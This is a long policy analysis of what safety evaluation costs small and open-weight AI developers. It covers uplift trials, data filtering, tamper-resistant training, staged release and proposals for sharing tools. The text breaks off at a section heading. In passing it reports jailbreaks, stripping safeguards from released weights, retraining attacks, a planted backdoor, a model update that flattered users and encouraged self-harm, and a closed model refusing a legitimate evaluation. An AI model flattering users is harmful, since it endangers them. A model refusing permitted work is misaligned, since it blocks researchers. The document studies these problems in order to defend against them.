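A small developer should get much of the benefit of falling AI prices if its models stay well behind the frontier, but will get little if it tries to keep up. The cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, but found that running the newest frontier models was becoming 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because those models are larger and reason for longer. Total bills for running benchmarks stayed flat or rose. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) likewise found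 that the price per completed task had stopped falling. These findings are compatible because last year's performance gets cheaper while developers move on to models that use more computation.

### Bringing in experts and volunteers

Researchers run uplift studies to find out whether a model would help a real person do something dangerous in a laboratory, because automated tests cannot show this. The studies compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

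*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt basic laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus. Access to AI models did not significantly raise the share who completed the core tasks, which surprised many experts. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to an account METR (2026) published.

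The account argues that talent is a bigger barrier than cost, since leading biology benchmarks cost similar amounts to create, an estimated $400,000 for one and $2.9 million for another. This is right for a frontier developer, but for a firm of ten people, $1.9 million could exceed a year's payroll, and a team of four would be 40% of the staff.

A smaller study is cheaper but may not answer the question. Suppose that 10% of novices succeed without a model and 25% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, each group needs about

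7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.15² ≈ 97 people,

or 194 in total, more than Active Site had. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports on a pilot that was too small to produce statistically significant results. Recruitment is laborious too. For the study in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), researchers invited more than 7,000 people, over 2,000 registered, and the team checked every one of them by hand to end up with 527 usable test teams.

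METR's account suggests running such trials about twice a year, separately from product releases, with cheaper tests in between. Companies could pool the money, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there. But the proposal covers only releases that a company can reverse. An open-weight developer can't tighten its safeguards after a later trial, so it needs the evidence before it publishes the weights.

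### Interpreting the results

This step is mostly reading transcripts, and nobody publishes a price for it. Hugging Face reports that in the leaderboard's logs, environmental errors occurred in about 40% of runs on two benchmarks, and agents' final answers broke the benchmark's explicit instructions in more than 60% of failed tasks. A model recorded as failing to hack a server may have faced a server that never started. Someone has to read the transcripts to find out, and for a biological test that person must also be able to recognise a correct answer.

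The developer then has to decide what the score means for the release, such as whether to go ahead if the model completes 12% of the dangerous tasks. A firm that has not settled this beforehand will have to decide as the launch date approaches.

### A budget for ten people

A hypothetical firm has ten employees, each costing $3,000 a week, for a yearly payroll of $1.56 million. It plans to publish the weights of a model that can act as an agent. It tests three versions: the model as released, a copy without its safeguards, and a copy retrained on harmful material. It runs each version through a set of agent tests eight times. The tests are free to use, but each run is assumed to cost $790, the sum of the medians above, which come from Ndzomga's figures. Outside specialists charge $1,000 a day. The wages, fees and amounts of time are also assumptions.

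| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | 2 staff weeks | $6,000 |
| Drawing out ability | 8 staff weeks, plus 20 retraining attempts at $50 | $25,000 |
| Computation for tests | 3 versions × 8 runs × $790 | $18,960 |
| Outside specialists | 20 days | $20,000 |
| Interpreting results | 6 staff weeks | $18,000 |
| Total | | $87,960 |

The firm could afford this once a year, at a cost equal to about 6% of its payroll. If it released six models a year and tested each this way, the cost would equal a third of its payroll. The estimate also depends on the kind of model. At the highest prices in the earlier table, computation alone would cost $183,120 and the total would be about $252,000. The firm could not afford an uplift trial like Active Site's.

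Labor accounts for $68,000 of the $87,960. If computation for the tests became 13 times cheaper, the total would fall by only a fifth, to about $70,500. If an experienced engineer from a frontier developer helped the firm halve its own staff time, it would save $24,000. A shared test saves a small developer the large cost of creating one, but most of the remaining cost is skilled work, which a duty that covers only software would not reduce much.

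### What developers report

Few developers publish much about safety. Those who do usually put it in the model card, the page that describes a model on a site like Hugging Face. *RiskRAG* (2025) found that about 86% of the 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 mentioned no risks. The other 64,000 contained only 2,672 different risk sections, so most publishers had copied theirs. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found a safety risk assessment for 9.76% of about 98,000 models.

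The amount of safety wording in a model card is more closely related to the model's developer than to its popularity, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Cards for models from Meta and Google had more of it than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Much of the wording was generic, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, and did not explain how the model had been tested. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) similarly found that about 65% of a sample of 100 cards mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

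These figures exaggerate the neglect somewhat, because many of the publishers only compressed or repackaged someone else's model, and a developer may run tests without writing about them. Neither the figures nor the best-known transparency index separates small developers from large ones. The index scores companies on 100 indicators, but its 2024 edition covered only 14 models. No survey in this literature counts how many small developers run a serious evaluation before release.

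### Lack of means or lack of incentive?

Richer developers do not consistently report more, which suggests that money is not the main obstacle. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 developers' release reports from 0 to 3 on how fully they covered matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. Academic developers averaged 0.77, and companies and nonprofits each averaged 0.56. BigScience, a volunteer research collaboration, scored 0.86, higher than OpenAI (0.74) and Anthropic (0.51) but lower than Google (1.30) and Meta (1.18). Some rich companies also reported less over time. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one.

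Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at model developers. One, from a company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that companies avoided reporting environmental impacts to avoid looking bad. Someone at a nonprofit blamed a lack of research staff, and a company interviewee supposed that nonprofits evaluate less widely because they have less money. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews did not represent small organisations well. Their study also left out dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, which cost more to test.

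For large developers, the evidence clearly favours lack of incentive as the explanation. For small ones, the explanation depends on what the step costs. A single pass through the seven benchmarks costs about $800 and an honest paragraph in a model card takes an hour, so lack of money does not explain why so many cards contain neither test results nor a specific warning. Lack of attention may explain part of it. Developers in the *RiskRAG* study said they usually concentrated on technical documentation and overlooked risks, and they welcomed examples of what to write. However, repeated tests on altered models are a real strain for a small firm, and large human trials are beyond its resources whatever its incentives.

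Small developers therefore need both the means and a reason to use the tools a programme supplies. If half of them have the means to use a test and 30% of that half have a reason to, u is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. Giving all small developers the means would raise u to 30% at most.

### Academic groups and closed models

University researchers have more reason to publish an unwelcome result, but less computing power and fewer staff. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go to the private sector. The PhD figure may be old, since Hugging Face gives about the same share for 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A single run of the GAIA benchmark on an expensive model can cost more than a graduate student's yearly travel budget.

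Studies with human participants are even harder. One researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) abandoned a fully developed proposal for a $300,000 experiment after losing a grant. Others described supervisors who discouraged work with human subjects or institutions that did not value it, so money would have removed only some of the obstacles.

Academic groups also depend on closed models, both as objects of study and as tools. A group that tests its own model may want a frontier model to generate attacks, grade the answers or serve as a comparison. Both uses require an account, which the provider can close. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much independent safety research, exposing researchers to bans or even lawsuits. They wrote that well-connected laboratories did such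 research anyway, while thousands of others might not take the risk.

Klyman and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, which would legally protect researchers who follow set rules of good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates had called for one in an open letter that March. Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to add it to a proposed law on access to social media platforms. They also wanted Congress to extend a Defense Department programme that pays people for finding security flaws, so that it also covers unsafe model behaviour. Several companies had told them they would not change their policies until the government required it.

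An attacker could claim to be a researcher to get the protection. Klyman and colleagues propose limiting it to people who follow strict rules, which is a better answer than their other argument, that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway and that testing adds no safety risk. That argument goes too far, because a published jailbreak can help people who would never have discovered it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would also protect good-faith research and auditing only if auditors comply with established best practices, and they want to avoid leaving harm for which nobody is liable.

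Some access has improved since 2024. The verification programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI now admit individual researchers for security work, and companies that sign the European code's safety chapter must give some independent evaluators free access. But Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours among the next steps in January 2026. They found that most outside assessments relied on public information and public products, and that deeper access usually came through individually negotiated contracts. METR has such access and receives computing credits from the companies it works with. Hatheway writes that organisations without such a relationship often cannot get full access to models and training data. A new research group would first have to build that relationship, and might hesitate to criticise a company whose credits it needed.

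### Public computing programmes

Governments mostly offer computing time. California's CalCompute is still a plan, so nobody can run a test on it yet. The consortium that SB 53 created must give the legislature a proposed design and funding framework by 1 January 2027, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025).

In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers time on public computers and credits donated by AI companies. Credits for closed models are useful to a group that needs one to generate attacks or grade outputs, but the donor's terms of service still apply.

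European programmes are more generous to small companies. The EU's AI Factories, built around publicly funded supercomputers, offer free computing time to start-ups and SMEs. The EU had chosen 19 sites for them by October 2025. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 specialised chips.

Isambard-AI could supply the computation for about 17 evaluations a day like the one budgeted above. The $18,960 budgeted for computation would buy about 7,600 chip-hours at $2.50 each, the rate Hugging Face uses for a comparable chip, and Isambard-AI provides that many in about 84 minutes. The ten-person firm would still have to find the other $69,000, nearly all of it for people's time.

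## Which safety tools still work after model weights are released

A small developer with the money and engineers to run a safety tool may still get no benefit from it, because hosted safeguards don't protect the copies of a published model that other people run. Tests and staged releases can prevent harm only before publication. Portable safeguards can keep working afterwards, but some work only if whoever runs the model installs them.

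| Tool | How it reduces risk | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Keep out banned or unidentified customers | Useless against anyone who downloads a copy |
| Usage monitoring | Reveals misuse, so the developer can intervene | Covers only the developer's own service |
| Input and output filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | Work only where the person or company running the model installs them |
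| Withdrawal | Ends access to a faulty model | Impossible for existing copies |
| Tests on tampered copies | Reveal what the model can do without safeguards | Too late for that model, but useful for the next |
| Staged release | Gives testers and defenders time before full access | Over |
| Filtered training data | Keeps the model from learning dangerous material | Still works, within limits |
| Tamper-resistant training | Makes dangerous abilities harder to restore | Works until someone retrains the model enough |

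### Control that ends with publication

The provider of a closed model can combine account checks, classifiers and monitoring. When someone finds a way past these safeguards, the provider can fix them for every user at once.

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could have stopped offering that model but could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

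Some open-weight developers, including the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), also sell access to their models on their own servers. They can run any hosted safeguard there, but a customer can avoid it by downloading the model.

### Filters that hosting companies could run

Downloading a very large model is much easier than running it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, describes a setup for serving the model that needs at least 64 specialised chips. Most people who want to use such a model will therefore go through a hosting company, which rents out access to models that others have published.

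A company that hosts an open-weight model can restore much of the control the developer gave up by releasing the weights. It can check accounts, watch for misuse and put a downloadable classifier in front of the model. If a legislature wanted shared classifiers to protect people from large open models, it would have to include hosting companies among the recipients, because a law that listed only "developers" would leave them out.

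The developer could also require hosts to use a classifier. Kimi K3's licence requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and such an agreement could include safety terms. Model providers earlier objected that nobody could comply with a European proposal to make every licensee test a model. That objection is weaker here because hosting companies advertise their services, so a developer can identify them.

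Hosts have reasons to resist running a classifier. It uses computing time, and customers whose harmless requests it blocks may move to a host without one. It also won't stop an attacker who can afford to rent chips and run the model without a filter. One popular program for serving models needs at least eight top-end chips to run Kimi K3. If each rented for $5 an hour, the attacker would pay $40 an hour. Smaller models are even easier to run privately. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, for example, fits on a single high-end chip.

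### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can try to remove dangerous material from the data before training, so that the model never learns it and cannot reveal it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in how much weapons-related biology their training data contained.

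The filter had two steps. A program first flagged any document containing enough of the terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on risky biology. A small classifier could then separate the dangerous documents from ordinary biology. For the main stage of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the total, because they preferred losing harmless text to missing dangerous text. In a shorter final stage, using both steps cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5%.

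Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $7,200 at $2.50 per chip-hour. The hypothetical company in Lyon, which trained its model on 2 trillion tokens, would pay about $26,000 if the cost rises in proportion to the text. It could afford that on revenue of $2 million. It also wouldn't need a frontier developer's permission, because the researchers have published their code.

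The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but they did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that scored each possible answer separately. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of related scientific text over 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the model's weights. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best existing defences added after training.

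This is a strong result, but the test had several limits:

- The attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 to rent at $3 per chip-hour. A determined group could afford much more.
- The test measured factual knowledge, not whether the model could guide someone through laboratory work.
- The unfiltered model knew only a moderate amount to begin with. The researchers stopped training once it answered half the questions on the public test correctly, and someone who always picked the longest answer would have got 46%. They therefore used harder versions of the test for their main results.
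- The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in front of them. When the researchers supplied the abstract of a relevant paper, the models answered questions about it well.

The last weakness matters less if the information is easy to find, because a person could read the paper without the model. It would matter more if the model could combine many papers that a novice would not understand.

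O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false biology, rather than only keeping them ignorant of the subject. They found no compelling evidence that this worked better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess.

### Where filtering works badly

Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss ineffective, and they conclude that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or tendencies such as rudeness. Results are hard to compare because developers rarely publish how much data they removed. O'Brien and Casper led both papers, so more tests by other groups would be useful.

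Filtering training data is harder for cybersecurity than for biology. A model trained without text about viruses can still write good software, but one trained without text about security flaws may write unsafe software and be unable to repair it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Data filtering, the most promising safeguard that still works after release, may therefore do least against hacking, the risk for which the evidence on recent open models is most detailed.

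Filtering training data is also of limited use to many small developers, because they adapt models that others have already trained. A start-up that adapts one of Alibaba's Qwen models can filter the data it adds, but it cannot remove text that Alibaba has already used. Filtering is therefore mainly useful to the much smaller number of organisations that train models from scratch.

### Training a model to resist tampering

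A start-up that adapts someone else's model could use safety methods that are applied after the main training. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles how the model processes dangerous topics while trying to preserve the rest. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, it did about as well as filtering until someone retrained the model. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened it. A hospital that retrained such a model on its own records might undo the protection without knowing.

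Adding circuit breaking fixed one of filtering's weaknesses, because models with both defences resisted answering dangerous questions even when given the relevant paper. But no defence in the study held up against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the paper.

Developers' own figures for defences against retraining need checking. Casper and colleagues write that papers often report resistance to retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outside testers usually break the defence within several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. An outside test is therefore at least as valuable to a small developer as the defence itself.

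Refusals also remain in a model after its weights are released, but anyone who has the weights can remove them. They are still useful because many people use models without modifying them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an American open-weight model that refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests but complies with only 81.5% of harmless ones. The report's safety chapter is about 40 pages long and includes tests by two outside companies, Gray Swan and Irregular, which is far more than Casper and colleagues found for most leading open models of 2025.

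Other portable tools help people trace a model rather than make it safer. A developer can hide a mark in the weights so that investigators can recognise copies, but compressing or retraining the model can erase many of these marks. Casper and colleagues list this problem among 16 open technical problems. A duty to share tools would not solve them, because nobody yet has a finished tool to share.

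### How Thinking Machines released Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026 after three kinds of tests. Its own staff tested the models' knowledge of dangerous subjects, their ability to act on it, and their responses to harmful requests in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. The four outside organisations described earlier ran their own tests. The company also retrained the models to bring out their most dangerous abilities, which few open-weight developers have reported doing.

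It then assessed whether publication would add material risk beyond that of existing open models, and concluded that this was unlikely. It did not treat weaker abilities as enough to prove safety, and also considered whether the models' handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising them, could make harmful abilities easier to use.

This is a good process for a company that publishes weights, and its best part is paying for outside testers before an irreversible decision. The comparison with existing models is more worrying, because if one careless developer publishes a dangerous model, every later developer can say that a similar model adds little risk. The accepted level of risk could keep rising even if each decision is reasonable. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would prevent this, but might also stop a careful company from publishing something attackers can already get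 elsewhere.

A small developer can do much of this process if someone supplies the tests, but the outside specialists are harder to replace. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides free software for measuring what an open model can do without its safeguards.

### Releasing a model in stages

Thinking Machines also proposes widening access gradually, for example by offering a monitored service first, then letting customers retrain the model on the company's servers, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends basing a release's openness on a rigorous risk assessment. A small developer needs servers and staff for the early stages, though it could rent the servers or give a few testers private access.

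Chinese developers have begun to do something similar. Z.ai said GLM-5.3's greater skill at finding and exploiting software flaws warranted safety testing before it published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American governments' testing bodies found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot later published the weights. Testing a model before its weights are published reduces risk only if some results would lead the developer to delay publication.

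A delay in releasing a model's weights is poor evidence, on its own, that the developer is being cautious. The research firm RedMonk found that developers now generally wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, but that their reasons have shifted from safety reviews to commercial decisions, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

More technical forms of partial release are not ready. A developer can keep part of a model on its own server, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and little is known about larger ones. Encryption could let users run a model without seeing its weights, but Casper and colleagues report that it works in practice only for models with tens of millions of parameters; Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many.

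### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind frontier closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones for experts. In the second, they attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

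Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the network. The other open model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, was about five months behind on the tasks but did worse on the network than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. The estimate therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than open models in general. AISI trusts the network results less because they come from fewer tests. The network also had no defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

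Open models were also cheaper to run. A long run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could run V4-Pro about 71 times, which may partly make up for its lower ability.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In its tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

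Better refusal training would have improved GLM-5.2's result and might have stopped a curious or impulsive person who would not bother to alter a model, but it would not have stopped a capable attacker for long. Small developers who want to use a closed model as a comparison in their own safety tests may have the same trouble SaferAI had with Opus 4.7, because the closed model's safeguards may block the test.

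Newer models have gone further. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, but it never gained full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks that required writing an exploit. The best closed models did so in 20 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that the strongest closed models clearly outperform it on the hardest operations, mainly because they sustain long attacks more reliably.

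By late September, GLM-5.3 scored close to Claude Mythos Preview on one test, less than six months after Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), found that GLM-5.3 fully hijacked a program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2.

Broader measures show similar gaps between open and closed models. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and that Epoch AI estimated four months. The engineer Sebastian Raschka found in December that most open models had appeared two to six months after a closed model with the same score, according to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The gap was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo. Casper and colleagues' range of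 6 to 12 months now looks too long for the best open models.

People with ordinary hardware are further behind the top model. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fit on one server scored 10 points below the top model on a general index, and the best that fit on one chip scored 23 points below. This gap protects against misuse by individuals more than misuse by criminal groups or governments, which can rent more powerful hardware.

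### Benefits that depend on the same openness

Access to a model's weights lets attackers alter it, but also lets other people study and use it. An organisation can run an open model without sending private data to the developer, adapt it to its own work, and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. Some safety research is impossible without weights. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how the missing data affects the models' internal workings.

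Open models also help defenders. When closed models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face's systems, GLM-5.2 analysed it. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, says in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that some companies offer special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Open models give these academics an alternative.

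Open models already cause harm, including models that are not the most advanced. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and people have published thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled.

Most benefits of releasing model weights do not require the newest dangerous abilities. A hospital that wants to keep its records private or a researcher studying how models store facts can usually work with a model that is poor at writing cyberattacks. The main exception is defenders investigating an advanced attack. This favours publishing most models freely and taking longer to test the few that approach a new level of dangerous ability. It also means the period when only closed companies have an ability is valuable mainly if defenders use that time to repair their systems.

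### Which tools are worth supplying, and when

The most developed frontier safeguards are the least useful to open-weight developers. Closed companies have put much of their effort into classifiers, account checks and monitoring because they run their own models and can act on the results. A start-up that sells a chatbot could use all of these tools, but a university group that publishes weights could use almost none of them after release. Counting the tools supplied would therefore overstate how much help the group had received.

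That group would gain more from good tests for altered copies, a way to run secret biological tests through a third party, and an experienced engineer's advice on what to filter. Frontier developers probably know much about filtering that they have not shared. O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned removing harmful material from training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A duty to supply could require them to disclose these details to other developers.

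Some of it would need vetting because, for example, a list of dangerous terms is useful for filtering but could also help someone find the material. Researchers must already register for the dataset from which O'Brien and colleagues made their list.

The gap also limits how late developers can share safety tools if those tools are to be used before an open model's release. Suppose a law gave a frontier developer a year after releasing a model to share the tests it had built for that model's new abilities. If open models matched those abilities after four to seven months, their weights would have been public for five to eight months when the tests arrived. A deadline of a month or two could still improve testing before release. Filtering has to begin even earlier, before the open-weight developer starts training, so guidance on it would have to reach developers before the frontier model itself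 came out.

### Developers outside the supplier's country

A duty to supply safety tools would miss many of the most widely used open models if it left out Chinese developers. Hall reports that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, were Chinese and open-weight. American or European legislators could order companies within their jurisdiction to offer these developers tools, but they would have more difficulty making a company in Beijing use them.

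Z.ai can download public tools such as Inspect or O'Brien and colleagues' filtering code as easily as a start-up in Lyon can. American export rules generally do not restrict publicly available software. The rules are a bigger obstacle for private tests and engineering help, because Z.ai is on the US Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to it without a licence. A duty to supply would need an exception to these rules or would have to exclude whatever they restrict.

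Hosted access is even less dependable. In June 2026 the US government limited Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to American citizens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A foreign developer that relied on an American model to grade its safety tests could have suddenly lost access to it. In July the White House accused Chinese companies of improperly copying American models and suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, @IT reports.

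Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers can keep capable models from malicious people elsewhere. If he is right, Americans and Europeans also have a self-interested reason to help foreign developers, since a badly tested model can harm them wherever it was developed. Z.ai's decision to test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights suggests that at least one Chinese company would use some of that help.

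Some safety tools would also help a rival or an attacker, including jailbreaks that still work on Claude and tests of hacking ability. Guidance on filtering biological data and a classifier that companies already publish carry less of this risk. Governments could start with those, whatever they decide about the rest.

Government testers could also run sensitive tests themselves and return only the results. UK AISI and CAISI used both public and private tests on Kimi K3 and published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Four days is too little time to retrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so testers would need access several weeks earlier for their results to change what the developer releases.

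## Proposals for reaching the developers left out

None of the laws described above entitles a small developer to a government test of its model before release. Researchers, lawyers and think tanks have published proposals that could fill part of this gap, though most were meant for outside researchers, app builders or regulators. Applying them to small developers sometimes requires adding a recipient or a penalty borrowed from other rules, such as those for medicines or insurance. The table marks these additions as inferred.

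It also shows which factor in the formula for reach each proposal mainly raises: eligibility (e), workable offers (a) or use (u).

| Proposal | Factor | Supplier | Recipient | Payer | Remedy for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small "analog" of each frontier model | e | Frontier developers | Anyone | Frontier developers | Fines, suspended releases, public notices |
| Open models in exchange for antitrust protection | e | Developers that claim the protection | Anyone | Those developers | Loss of the protection (inferred) |
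| Filters switched on by default | a, u | Developers that sell access | Businesses that build on their models | Developers, where the filter is free | None specified |
| A testing service funded by a levy | a, u | Independent evaluators | Small developers (inferred) | AI companies | Right to a test by a deadline (inferred) |
| Filters run by hosting companies | u | Frontier developers (inferred) | Hosting companies | Hosts and their customers | Fines (inferred) |
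| Duties based on capability | e | A government board (inferred) | Developers of capable models, whatever their size | Government (inferred) | No penalty until the test arrives (inferred) |

The proposals work differently for different recipients, as two examples show. The first is the ten-person firm whose evaluation budget came to about $88,000. In this example, the firm has retrained one of Alibaba's Qwen models and plans to publish the result. The second is Alibaba itself, which has money and engineers but may have no reason to use another company's tools.

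### A small copy of every frontier model

Upadhyay and colleagues propose a mandate under which a laboratory would distil each frontier model into a small analog, training the small model to imitate the large one. It would publish the analog with a general description of the training data and enough documentation for others to repeat the process. After a voluntary first year, regulators could fine a laboratory that refused, suspend its future releases or publicise the refusal.

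The evidence for the mandate comes from methods that transfer a correction from one model to another. Researchers find a pattern in a small model's internal activity that changes a behaviour, then train a simple network to translate the pattern for a second model. This worked for seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, and the translated patterns usually came within 5% to 10% of ones developed directly on the second model. In the backdoor experiment described earlier, one of the two larger models belonged to a different family from the small one, which is encouraging for small developers because their models will rarely belong to the same family as the analog.

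However, the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves and knew what to look for. Upadhyay and colleagues also concede that some behaviours may appear only in models of frontier size, so nobody could study them in an analog. This is a serious weakness for overseeing frontier models, but it matters less to small developers, whose own models would probably lack those behaviours too.

The estimated cost of $92,759 looks too low. It allows 5,700 chip-hours to train an analog with 8 billion parameters. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a good working rate for a leading chip in 2025, that is about 8.2 × 10^21 FLOP. This is enough to train on about 170 billion tokens, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. But the mandate calls for the frontier model's own training data, which probably runs to trillions of tokens. With 15 trillion, training would take about 500,000 chip-hours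 and cost $6 million at the paper's prices. That is roughly 7% of the frontier training budget the paper assumes, instead of 0.1%. A frontier developer could still afford this, and might need less data if it relied more on distillation.

An analog could also spread abilities that the laboratory wanted to contain. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security evaluation before release and suggest output filters as further protection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people can trivially disable such filters on an open-weight model.

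The ten-person firm would get a model to experiment on but no test or filter for its own model, and it has no researchers to spare. It would have to wait for a university to turn the analog into something it could use. Alibaba has researchers who could start immediately, and they could also legally study what a competitor's model had learned.

### Open models in exchange for antitrust protection

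In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose a condition for the antitrust safe harbour that frontier laboratories want. Laboratories that claimed the protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

The memo's proposal mainly aims to compete with Chinese models, but it could also make small developers safer, because many of them adapt other people's models. The memo cites a 2025 government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. A firm that started from a more resistant model would have less to fix, at least until it retrained the model. The licence also matters when a firm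 chooses which model to adapt. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

A laboratory that declined the protection would have no obligations. It would decline if, for example, the protection were worth $10 million to it and publishing a strong model would lose it $50 million in sales. Laboratories already share some safety information without the protection. Gupta and his co-authors acknowledge that few models could beat the Chinese ones and also be published safely and without harming the laboratory's intellectual property.

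Congress could ask for safety tools instead, although the memo does not suggest this. If preparing some tests and a classifier for small developers cost $1 million, the same laboratory would accept the trade. The ten-person firm could then use these tools on its current model, without switching to an American one. Neither version would give Alibaba much reason to change its models, but the memo's version might draw away some of Alibaba's users.

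### Filters that come switched on

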